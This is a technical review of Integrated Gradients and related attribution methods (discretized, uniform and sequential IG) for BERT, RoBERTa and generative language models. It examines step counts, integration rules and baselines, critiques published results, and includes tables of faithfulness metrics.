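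An artificial example shows how the error can rise as steps are added. Suppose the slope is 200 between $\alpha = 0.1485$ and $\alpha = 0.1535$, and zero everywhere else. The spike is 0.005 wide, so the true area is 1. A right Riemann sum gives the following estimates:

| Steps | Points in the spike | Estimated total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 200 | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
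| 300 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.00 | 0% |

With 50 steps, the nearest points are 0.14 and 0.16, so the sum misses the spike. With 100 steps, one point lands in the spike but represents a stretch of 0.01, twice the spike's width. The result at 200 steps is correct by luck. Makino and colleagues write that texts with narrower stretches of changing gradient need fewer steps. This seems to be a mistake, since a coarse grid misses narrow spikes.

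The errors are also uneven across words. In the texts that Makino and colleagues coloured by score, the scores of a few words changed a lot between a fixed step count and the ideal one, while the rest hardly changed. They suspect that the gradients for those few words swing between positive and negative. The swings cancel over the whole path, but a coarse grid may sample only the positive or only the negative gradients and give the word too large a score. Too few steps can therefore change which word gets the highest score.

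### Doubling the steps for each text

Researchers usually fix one step count for a whole model or dataset. Makino and colleagues list earlier text-classification studies that used between 10 and 1,000 steps, and Aghababaei and colleagues later chose 300 for their RoBERTa model of agency. The proposed alternative is to start each text at a small power of two and double the count until the error is small enough or stops changing.

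Makino and colleagues warn that the repeated runs may increase the total cost. Starting from $s$ steps and stopping at $N$, the runs add up to

$$s + 2s + 4s + \dots + N = 2N - s ,$$

or nearly twice the cost of going straight to $N$. However, the evenly spaced points of a right Riemann sum allow a saving. Doubling keeps all the old points and adds the midpoints between them. If $R_m$ is the right sum and $M_m$ the midpoint sum with $m$ steps, then

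$$R_{2m} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_m + M_m).$$

A Captum user can therefore keep the attributions from the right sum, run the midpoint rule with the same number of steps and average the two. This uses every gradient, for a total of $N$ gradient evaluations. It doesn't work with Captum's default Gauss-Legendre rule, because its points change when the step count doubles.

For the 100 texts with BERT-large on AG News, a fixed 1,000 steps would take 100,000 gradient computations. If every text instead started at 125 steps, 60 stopped there and the other 40 went on to 1,000, the total would be 47,500, less than half as many. The procedure also needs an upper limit, because two texts never reached 5% within 1,000 steps.

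*XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, set its step counts in a similar way. Its final calculation used 512 points for 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. This required 73,216 gradients, 27.9% of the number needed to use 2,048 points for every reference. That total excludes the earlier runs and checks, so the real reduction was smaller.

### What the 5% criterion can miss

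A small change in output inflates the approximation error. With a maximum-entropy baseline, this is most likely for texts that the classifier is itself unsure about. This may well explain the errors above 700%. For a right Riemann sum with $m$ steps,

$$|\delta| \le \frac{V}{m},$$

where $V$ is the sum of all the rises and falls of the slope $g'$ along the path. An error of 700% at 5,000 steps therefore requires $V$ to be at least 35,000 times the change in output. If the output changed by 5 logits, $V$ would have to be at least 175,000. If it changed by 0.01, 350 would be enough, which is much easier to believe. Makino and colleagues don't report the output changes, so their data can't settle the matter. But an error of 700% on a change of 0.01 is a delta of 0.07 logits, which most users could ignore.

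One way to handle such texts is to combine an absolute tolerance with a relative one. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) does this when comparing each IG score at two step counts, accepting a score if the two values differ by at most 0.0001 electronvolts plus 5% of the score. A similar rule for a text classifier could accept a delta below, for example, 0.05 logits plus 5% of the change in output. The paper's completeness check only keeps the denominator at or above one millionth, which prevents division by zero but still allows huge percentages.

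Another weakness is that the error may fall within 5% by accident, as it did at 200 steps in the spike example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found many such cases on image classifiers, for example where 5 samples gave very accurate scores but 4 or 6 gave poor ones. It therefore accepted a step count only if the scores stayed within 5% of the exact ones for up to five more samples. Makino and colleagues' definition has no such check, so their "ideal" counts are best read as lower limits.

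Even a delta of zero doesn't prove that the scores are correct, because errors in the scores of different words can cancel. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_2$ on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the true scores are 1 and 0. A right Riemann sum with 10 steps gives 1.1 and −0.1. The delta is zero, but a user would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ counted slightly against the class.

This happens in real networks too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found large errors in image attributions at step counts chosen to make the totals match.

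It helps to compare the scores themselves across step counts. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* compared IG scores at various step counts with a 300-step reference for the image classifier AlexNet, and settled on 128 steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) compared rankings, also on images. The top contributions at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps for the vast majority of images. Ranking overlap is a sensible test for anyone who only wants to know which words matter most.

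Stable scores can still be wrong. In the spike example, the scores at 25 and 50 steps agree perfectly because both miss the spike. The delta reveals this error, and comparing scores reveals errors that cancel in the total. A cautious procedure is to double the steps until the delta is small and the word scores hardly change at the next doubling. In the BERT-large calculation above, the extra run raises the total from 47,500 gradients to 95,000, almost as many as using a fixed 1,000 steps for every text.

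### Which integration rule to use

The table compares Captum's five integration rules on two slopes, each with a true area of 1 under its curve. One is the smooth curve $5\alpha^4$, integrated with four steps, and the other is the narrow spike from before, integrated with 100 steps.

| Rule | Where it samples | Smooth curve | Narrow spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sum | Start of each interval | 0.48 | 2.00 |
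| Right sum | End of each interval | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Midpoint | Middle of each interval | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Trapezoid | Both ends, averaged | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Gauss-Legendre | Uneven points | 1.00 | 2.25 |

Gauss-Legendre is exact on the smooth curve, where the one-sided sums are poor, but no rule is accurate on the spike. The left, right and trapezoid rules give the same answer on the spike because they differ only in how they weight the two ends of the path, where the slope is zero. The right sum exceeds the trapezoid by $(g'(1) - g'(0))/2m$, so switching between them helps only when the slopes at the two ends differ.

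*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that, on three image classifiers, the trapezoid rule needed fewer samples than the right sum to stay within 5% of the exact scores. The averages were 92, 92 and 223 samples for the trapezoid rule and 139, 148 and 278 for the right sum, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. According to *SyReNN* (2021), the official IG code then switched to the trapezoid rule. The attribution library Xplique also uses it.

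The library tdhook, which adapts Captum's integration code, implements the trapezoid rule with $n$ points spaced from 0 to 1, but gives them weights that add up to $(n-1)/n$ instead of 1. Even on a linear model, this makes the scores 2% too small with 50 steps. Testing an installed library on a linear model is a quick way to check for this problem.

The Gauss-Legendre estimate is

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{t_k + 1}{2}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i},$$

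with fixed points $t_k$ between −1 and 1 and weights $w_k$ that add up to 2. It is exact whenever the slope is a polynomial of degree $2m - 1$ or less. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, exploit this by building a graph network entirely from polynomials, so that they know in advance how many points give exact scores. BERT and RoBERTa contain softmax, GELU and LayerNorm, none of which is a polynomial, so no such number exists for them.

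Captum's guide calls Gauss-Legendre the fastest rule but gives no measurements on transformers. Makino and colleagues instead found that Riemann sums consistently had smaller errors than Gauss-Legendre on their classifiers. The Japanese version of their paper specifies that these were right Riemann sums, whose average error fell faster as steps were added.

Spikes could explain the disagreement. Gauss-Legendre points crowd towards the ends of the path, so they are further apart than evenly spaced points from about $\alpha = 0.11$ to $\alpha = 0.89$, with gaps 57% wider in the middle. A narrow spike in this region is therefore easier to miss, and the rule's accuracy on smooth curves doesn't extend to spikes.

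The comparison may also be unreliable because it uses average errors, which a few texts with errors of several hundred percent can dominate. The Gauss-Legendre formula that Makino and colleagues print is wrong, because it puts the weights inside the model's input instead of multiplying the gradients by them. This is only a misprint if they used Captum's code, but the comparison is invalid if they programmed the formula as printed.

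There is therefore too little evidence to say which rule is best for BERT or RoBERTa. Trying both rules on a few dozen texts, with the same number of steps, would show which gives smaller deltas for a given model and baseline. The right sum is more practical for doubling the number of steps because it can reuse the earlier gradients.

### Flat stretches and better-placed points

Spacing the steps evenly seems wasteful if the output changes only in short stretches. However, research on image classifiers suggests that it is risky to concentrate the steps only in the steep parts.

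Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its total change. For the Inception-v3 network, this point came at $\alpha = 0.28$ on average. The remaining 72% of the path contributed a tenth of the total change, but the norm of its attribution vector was about 2.5 times that of the first part. The individual pixels' contributions there are large but mostly cancel when summed.

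An error in the flat part can thus change many scores while barely affecting the delta. Makino and colleagues found that gradients are near zero along most of the path, but they don't specify whether their plots show the slope of the output or the gradients for individual words. The slope can be near zero even when the gradients for individual words are not.

Miglani and colleagues propose using only the part of the path before the split. The resulting scores did better than full IG on a pixel-removal test (0.284 against 0.249 on Inception-v3) and were less sensitive to noise added to the image. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates on the region where the output changes. However, dropping the flat part changes the quantity being computed, so no step count will make the shortened scores agree with ordinary IG. They account for only 90% of the change in output.

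In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) keep the whole integral but sample the steep parts more finely. They divide the path into a few equal intervals, measure how much the class probability changes in each, and allot steps in proportion to the square root of that change. On ImageNet photographs, this method reached the same delta 2.6 to 3.6 times faster than even spacing. But the same delta doesn't necessarily mean equally accurate scores, because the method takes steps away from the flat stretches, where errors barely change the total. Using probabilities reduces this problem, because their gradients shrink as the probability approaches 1.

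Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, choose the points once for a whole model. Their method, RiemannOpt, uses 200 images to estimate how fast the gradients change at each position, then places the points to minimize an upper bound on the error. For ordinary IG on Inception-v3, the average relative errors were as follows:

| Steps | Even spacing | RiemannOpt |
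|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

The advantage of optimized points over evenly spaced ones is large at 16 steps and gone by 128. Swain and Singhi claim a fourfold reduction in steps, but that result is for a variant of IG that gradually sharpens a blurred image. For ordinary IG, 16 optimized points don't quite match 32 evenly spaced ones.

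A fixed set of points suits these images because the gradients change fastest at about the same place for all of them, near $\alpha = 0.1$, where the picture becomes bright enough to recognize. Text has no equivalent of brightness, and Makino and colleagues found that the location of the steep stretches differs from text to text. A schedule tuned on some reviews could therefore easily miss the steep stretches in others. A fixed schedule might work better for a RoBERTa path that shrinks the whole embedding to zero before LayerNorm, because nearly all the change then comes early for every text.

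## Paths that pass near real words: discretized integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) samples points along a straight line, however the steps are placed. Sanyal and Ren object to the straight line because the points between two word embeddings don't correspond to any word. Their method, discretized integrated gradients (DIG), instead follows a path that passes close to real words. DIG improved on IG for BERT and DistilBERT but not reliably for RoBERTa, and later experiments suggest that the choice of baseline matters more than the shape of the path.

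### Inputs the model never saw

RoBERTa's embedding table has about 50,000 rows in a space of 768 dimensions. A straight line from the padding embedding to "good" will almost certainly pass through no other row. Training only ever gave the model those rows as word embeddings, so Sanyal and Ren argue that gradients computed between them may be a poor guide to how the model treats text. They measure the problem with the word-approximation error, the average distance from the points $w^k$ on a word's path to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary $V$:

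$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\,\min_{v \in V}\, \lVert w^k - v\rVert .$$

For straight paths on SST-2, the error was 0.302 for BERT, 0.344 for DistilBERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa. These figures aren't directly comparable, because words may be further apart in RoBERTa's embedding table.

The obvious reply is that nothing goes wrong mathematically. The model gives an output for any vector, the gradient exists all along the line, and the attributions still add up to the change in output. That is all true, but completeness only fixes the total. Take the earlier "not bad" model, $F(n, b) = -b + 2nb$, and add a term:

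$$F_2(n, b) = -b + 2nb + 6n(1-n)b .$$

The new term is zero whenever $n$ is 0 or 1, so the two models agree on all four possible texts. With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives "not" 1 and "bad" 0 for the first model, but "not" 0 and "bad" 1 for the second. Both pairs sum to 1. The attributions differ only because the models differ on inputs that no text can produce, which is the concern about faithfulness.

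A mask baseline doesn't remove the concern, because the model was trained on only the two ends of the path. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* incorrectly describes the whole path as a series of states the model was trained on.

### Building a path from neighbouring words

DIG builds a path for each word, working backwards from the word to the baseline (padding, in the original experiments). It first lists the nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary. It then repeats two operations until it has enough points:

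1. Choose one of the neighbours as an anchor.
2. Adjust the anchor so that every dimension lies between the current point and the baseline.

If $w$ is the current point, $w'$ the baseline and $a$ the anchor, the adjusted point $c$ is

$$c_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j \text{ lies between } w_j \text{ and } w'_j,\\ w_j - \tfrac{1}{m}(w_j - w'_j) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each dimension therefore moves only towards its baseline value and never doubles back. The search then continues from the neighbours of the anchor. (The printed pseudocode leaves out this update. Taken literally, it would produce the same point $m$ times.)

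Sanyal and Ren offer two ways to choose the anchor. Greedy picks the neighbour that the adjustment moves the least. MaxCount picks the one with the most dimensions already in range. They can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose the word is at (1.0, 0.2), the baseline at (0, 0), and $m = 5$:

| Neighbour | Dimensions in range | Adjusted point | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.5) | 1 | (0.7, 0.16) | 0.34 |
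| (1.1, 0.25) | 0 | (0.8, 0.16) | 0.31 |

MaxCount takes the first neighbour and Greedy the second.

The adjustment moves the path away from real words again. If the three values in a dimension were unrelated, the anchor's value would fall between the other two only a third of the time, so most coordinates of the adjusted point would come from the formula rather than from a word. On RoBERTa, MaxCount reduced the word-approximation error on SST-2 from 0.669 to 0.439, which is still far from zero.

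The error also doesn't measure whether the words at each point on the path fit together. All the words move at once, so each point is a whole sentence of near-words chosen without regard to each other. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) make this objection for genetic data in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*. There, DIG can produce a genotype that nobody carries, even though each variant in it is plausible. They use paths through real people's genotypes instead. This approach is hard to apply to text because real reviews rarely match each other position by position. Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that they don't strongly enforce the meaning of the intermediate sentences.

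### What the axioms still guarantee

Completeness holds for the exact integral because it holds on each segment and the segments join end to end. Linearity and dummy also hold because the path doesn't depend on the classifier's output. Symmetry doesn't hold, since an anchor can have different values in two otherwise interchangeable dimensions.

Sanyal and Ren also list implementation invariance, but Niwarthana and colleagues point out that two networks can compute the same function of their discrete inputs through different embeddings and still get different scores. This is also true of ordinary IG. With DIG, unlike ordinary IG, a word's score can also depend on the embeddings of words that aren't in the input. For example, changing the embedding of "never" could change the score of "not" in a review that doesn't contain "never", because it could change the anchors.

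*Sequential Integrated Gradients* shows that the numerical sum only needs the position along the path to increase. Individual dimensions don't have to move in one direction, although Sanyal and Ren say they do. The restriction is still useful because it keeps a dimension fixed when its value is the same in the text and the baseline, so unchanged start and end markers score zero, as they do in ordinary IG.

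### Uneven steps and the convergence delta

DIG multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next:

$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x) = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big).$$

The implementation in tint, an attribution library, runs from the baseline to the text and gives the last point a step of zero. It is therefore a left Riemann sum, which does not use the gradient at the text.

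The search determines the length of each step, and long steps increase the error. Niwarthana and colleagues give an error bound for each segment that grows with the square of its length. For $F(x) = x^2$ between 0 and 1, the error of a left sum is the sum of the squared steps. The true value is 1, but four equal steps give an estimate of 0.75, and steps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.48.

Asking for more points doesn't help, because it produces a different path instead of a finer version of the same one. Sanyal and Ren measured the convergence delta in percent for DistilBERT on SST-2, using MaxCount:

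| Points | IG | DIG |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| 300 | 0.7 | 11.0 |

They attribute the rise to longer paths, but the adjustment formula may also contribute. In a dimension where no anchor is ever in range, each move covers $1/m$ of the remaining distance, so $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original distance is left after $m$ moves. That is 36% for 30 moves and 37% for 300, and the final jump to the baseline has to cover it.

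To reduce the delta, they keep the path and insert the midpoint of every segment. Three rounds of this produced eight times as many segments and reduced the delta from 4.9% to 1.9%. On a smooth curve, the same refinement should cut a left sum's error to roughly an eighth. The midpoints lie between near-words, so a more exact DIG integral requires more of the unfamiliar inputs that the method was meant to avoid. In this experiment, though, the midpoints barely raised the word-approximation error, from 0.227 to 0.233.

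### Spacing the points evenly

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (uniform DIG below) tries to keep the path close to the straight line. It places equally spaced points on the line, then looks for words near each point, chooses an anchor by Greedy or MaxCount, and adjusts it as before. Since each search starts from the line and not from the previous anchor, the path can't drift far, and its steps should be more even.

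The deltas did fall, but not to a comfortable level. These are the median percentages, with one round of midpoints:

| Dataset | DistilBERT: DIG | DistilBERT: uniform DIG | BERT: DIG | BERT: uniform DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 43.6 | 25.9 |
| IMDB | 30.5 | 20.1 | 110.4 | 15.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34.6 | 31.5 | 71.8 | 26.0 |

Every figure is well above the usual 5% tolerance. The 33.0% for DIG is also hard to reconcile with the 3.7% that Sanyal and Ren reported for the same model and dataset after one round of midpoints. The two papers may have calculated the percentage differently.

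Uniform DIG also replaces the padding baseline with the mask token. The justification is the near-zero rule of Sundararajan and colleagues, together with measurements of the model's output on baselines of different lengths:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

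Mask inputs produce outputs close to zero only at lengths of about 25 tokens or more, so by this criterion they would be a poor baseline for very short texts. The paper doesn't specify which model or class the outputs belong to, but some are above 1, so they can't be probabilities.

The paper suggests that padding does worse because training may have changed its embedding. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* gives the opposite reason for doubting padding, that training never changed its embedding.

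### Results on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa

Sanyal and Ren compared the methods on SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review sentences. They measured log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. To compute log-odds, they replaced the top 20% of words with padding and averaged the logarithm of the predicted class's new probability divided by its old one. Lower is better for log-odds and sufficiency. Each cell lists log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in that order.

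| Model and dataset | IG | DIG, Greedy | DIG, MaxCount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | −0.950, 0.248, 0.275 | −1.222, 0.310, 0.237 | −1.259, 0.307, 0.241 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | −0.446, 0.182, 0.224 | −0.878, 0.319, 0.133 | −0.795, 0.296, 0.152 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.424, 0.208, 0.189 | −0.501, 0.257, 0.184 | −0.467, 0.231, 0.190 |
| BERT, SST-2 | −0.670, 0.237, 0.396 | −0.879, 0.292, 0.374 | −0.777, 0.272, 0.377 |
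| BERT, IMDB | −0.641, 0.107, 0.295 | −1.152, 0.221, 0.240 | −0.995, 0.195, 0.245 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.789, 0.203, 0.418 | −1.056, 0.267, 0.416 | −0.874, 0.237, 0.430 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | −0.738, 0.222, 0.250 | −0.756, 0.218, 0.215 | −0.826, 0.227, 0.238 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | −0.733, 0.226, 0.084 | −0.683, 0.198, 0.100 | −0.470, 0.121, 0.213 |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.368, 0.149, 0.317 | −0.393, 0.148, 0.294 | −0.361, 0.133, 0.332 |

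On DistilBERT and BERT, Greedy beats IG in all 18 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. On RoBERTa, Greedy beats IG in four of nine comparisons and MaxCount beats it in three. IG is better on every measure for RoBERTa on IMDB.

Sanyal and Ren overstate their results when they describe DIG as better than all the other methods on every measure in eight of nine settings. For example, gradient times input has better sufficiency than either version of DIG on all three BERT classifiers.

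Human judges also preferred DIG to IG for both a DistilBERT and a BERT classifier when they ranked the highlights in 50 sentences from each of two datasets. Their preference shows that the highlights looked convincing, but it is not evidence that the classifiers used those words.

The gains also probably didn't come from closeness to real words. In one ablation on DistilBERT, Sanyal and Ren picked each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary. Log-odds on IMDB still improved from IG's −0.446 to −0.834, about 90% of the way to the best DIG result. On Rotten Tomatoes, random anchors gave about 65% of the gain, so most of the improvement on both datasets didn't depend on a careful search for neighbours.

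### The path or the baseline?

Aghababaei and colleagues left DIG out of their RoBERTa study partly because it does not consistently improve on IG for that model. They cite only Sanyal and Ren, whose table supports this claim. A later rerun in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* complicates the claim because it tested both methods with both baselines. The table below gives comprehensiveness, with the published results for uniform DIG in the last column.

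| Model and dataset | IG, padding | DIG, padding | IG, mask | DIG, mask | Uniform DIG, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.389 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.186 | 0.297 | 0.534 | 0.304 | 0.365 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.293 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
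| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.280 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.405 | 0.263 | not tested |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.169 | 0.187 | 0.441 | 0.186 | not tested |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.354 | 0.223 | not tested |

With padding, DIG was slightly better than IG on RoBERTa, winning eight of nine comparisons across the three measures. Even the IMDB result reversed in DIG's favor, mainly because IG's comprehensiveness was 0.169 rather than the 0.226 Sanyal and Ren had found. With masks, IG won all nine. The claim about RoBERTa holds, though it slightly understates DIG's performance with padding and overstates it with masks.

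Changing the baseline had a much larger effect than changing the path. For RoBERTa on SST-2, bending the path with a padding baseline raised comprehensiveness by 0.022, while switching plain IG from a padding baseline to a mask baseline raised it by 0.178.

This also undermines the case for uniform DIG. The paper compares uniform DIG from a mask baseline with IG and DIG, but its IG figures for SST-2 are identical to Sanyal and Ren's padding results. The comparison therefore changes both the path and the baseline. Plain IG with masks has higher comprehensiveness than uniform DIG in all six settings where both results exist. The experiments used different samples of IMDB, so small gaps mean little, but these results don't show that the bent path helps. Uniform DIG also took six times as long as IG when both used 30 steps.

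Question answering on SQuAD, with BERT, is the only task without an outside comparison. Uniform DIG had a comprehensiveness of 0.742 for the start of the answer, against 0.732 for IG and 0.724 for DIG. Again, these results don't separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline.

Research on images has found a similar result with better controls. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) studied methods that use image generators to keep the path near realistic pictures. They note that with fixed endpoints, bending the path can only move credit between features, and only if the features interact. When they straightened the generated paths but kept the endpoints, the attributions were as good or better. Replacing a black baseline with random noise improved the attributions without any generator. Words in a text interact a great deal, so the path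 could matter more for text, but a fair test would also have to hold the baseline fixed.

### Integrating from zero in generative models

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger form of the concern about unfamiliar inputs, concluding that path integration worsens attributions in large language models. They used IG, with 20 steps from an all-zero baseline, to explain how six generative models predicted the last word of story passages (the LAMBADA task) and of translations from German. To test the scores, they set the embeddings of the top-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of tokens to zero and measured the change in the correct word's log-probability. A more negative change indicates better attributions.

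| Model | LAMBADA: IG | LAMBADA: gradient times input | Translation: IG | Translation: gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.36 | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

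Gradient times input is IG with a single step from zero, so the table isolates the effect of the path. IG was clearly worse than gradient times input in six cases, about equal in five and better in one. When removed tokens were replaced with padding instead of zeros, IG was worse only on the two LLaMA models. "Worsens" is therefore too strong as a general claim, but 20 times the computation rarely improved the results.

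In one example sentence, Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the start of the path. At about $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradients were very large and concentrated on the first few tokens. They blame attention sinks, the tendency of these models to give early tokens a lot of attention regardless of what the tokens mean. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

Their way of scoring tokens may have made this worse. They take the length of each token's attribution vector instead of the sum of its entries, so the large contributions that arise near zero, before a normalization step, can't cancel out within a token.

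The finding supports existing doubts about shrinking every embedding to zero in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, a method that already did badly on BERT's planted shortcuts. The explanation applies less well to these classifiers. Generative models read from left to right, so only the first token is available to every position, whereas every token in BERT and RoBERTa can attend to every other. Classifier baselines also usually keep the start and end markers. Liu and colleagues did not test IG with a mask or padding baseline or report convergence deltas, so their results are evidence against one baseline at 20 steps, not against path integration in general.

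## Moving one word at a time: sequential integrated gradients and the mask baseline

Discretized integrated gradients gives each word a nonlinear path but still moves all the words at once, so the sentence halfway along may mean something different from the original or nothing at all. Enguehard's *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (SIG) instead moves one word at a time, starting from the mask token, and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. On RoBERTa, plain IG with the mask token as its baseline does about as well as SIG.

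### One path for each word

For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the original text with only that word masked. The attribution of the word's dimension $j$ is

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^{\,i}_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^{\,i} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^{\,i})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha .$$

This is the ordinary IG formula with a separate baseline for every word. A sentence of 25 words has 25 paths, and each path supplies the score of one word. Only word $i$ differs between the two ends of its path, so completeness applies to that word alone:

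$$\sum_{j} \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i}).$$

(The paper prints this sum over $i$, but its text makes clear that the sum runs over the word's dimensions.)

The right-hand side is the change in output when that word alone is replaced by a mask, so two forward passes give the word's score exactly, without gradients. Computing the score this way is called occlusion. For 25 words, occlusion takes 26 forward passes, while SIG with 50 steps takes 1,250 forward and 1,250 backward passes. SIG's extra computation only breaks each score down over 768 dimensions, which the next step adds up again, and it introduces some integration error. Enguehard compares SIG with five other gradient-based methods but not with occlusion.

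When a word is split into several tokens, SIG scores each one separately. In one of the paper's examples, SIG highlights the token "ea" in "greasiest", while IG highlights "gr". Because the model can still use the remaining tokens when one is masked, the sum of a word's SIG token scores is not the effect of masking the whole word. Measuring that effect requires masking all the word's tokens together.

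### Scores that don't add up

In the earlier "not bad" model, $F(n, b) = -b + 2nb$, SIG counts the interaction $2nb$ twice, once for each word. Let 0 stand for a mask. As before, "not" scores 2 when only "not" is masked in the baseline, and "bad" scores 1 when only "bad" is masked. The scores total 3, but the output changes by only 1 between two masks and the full text.

Words that duplicate each other cause the opposite error. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough to convince the classifier:

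$$F(s, r) = s + r - sr .$$

Masking one word changes nothing, because the other still does the job.

| Text | Change from all masks | IG scores | IG total | SIG scores | SIG total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2, 1 | 3 |
| "superb", "brilliant" | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The second row is a concern for anyone explaining long reviews, which tend to repeat their verdict. The flat-spot problem recurs here because SIG's paths start from nearly complete texts and may never leave the region where the output is flat.

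Finally, SIG divides the word scores by their norm. For "not bad", scores of 2 and 1 become 0.89 and 0.45. Scores of 0.002 and 0.001 would become the same pair, so the reader can no longer see whether masking a word mattered at all. The division doesn't change the ranking of the words, and the published tests use only the ranking. It is better to skip this step when the user wants to know how many logits a word contributed.

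### Which axioms survive

Enguehard's method keeps implementation invariance and the word-by-word form of completeness above. Sensitivity follows from that completeness, because the attributions across a word's embedding dimensions sum to zero if masking the word leaves the output unchanged. This is correct, but it also means that "superb" and "brilliant" both score zero, since masking either one alone doesn't change the output.

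The paper says that symmetry holds between the dimensions of one word but not between words. Its counterexample is a model with $F(x_1, x_2) = F(x_2, x_1)$ that is given the same word $w$ twice. The paper claims that the two copies get different scores because their baselines differ. This looks like a mistake, because the first copy's score is $F(w, w) - F(\text{mask}, w)$ and the second's is $F(w, w) - F(w, \text{mask})$, which are equal when $F$ is symmetric. Symmetry can still fail for two single dimensions in different words, since the first word's other dimensions change along one path and the second word's change along the other.

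Dividing by the norm also breaks linearity, which the paper doesn't discuss. Under linearity, doubling every logit should double the scores, but after the division the scores stay the same.

### Results on nine classifiers

The experiments follow Sanyal and Ren's, using the same three models and three datasets and a cut-off at the top 20% of words. IG and SIG used 50 steps. Each cell lists log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

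| Model and dataset | IG, mask | SIG, mask | SIG, padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | −1.96, 0.445, 0.151 | −2.02, 0.473, 0.099 | −1.99, 0.466, 0.108 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | −1.50, 0.534, 0.043 | −1.95, 0.564, 0.004 | −2.16, 0.585, 0.006 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.54, 0.341, 0.163 | −0.53, 0.331, 0.134 | −0.75, 0.378, 0.109 |
| BERT, SST-2 | −0.98, 0.345, 0.352 | −1.19, 0.392, 0.312 | −1.30, 0.393, 0.331 |
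| BERT, IMDB | −1.58, 0.302, 0.224 | −2.12, 0.364, 0.124 | −1.96, 0.352, 0.152 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −1.19, 0.307, 0.410 | −1.52, 0.390, 0.349 | −1.55, 0.360, 0.393 |
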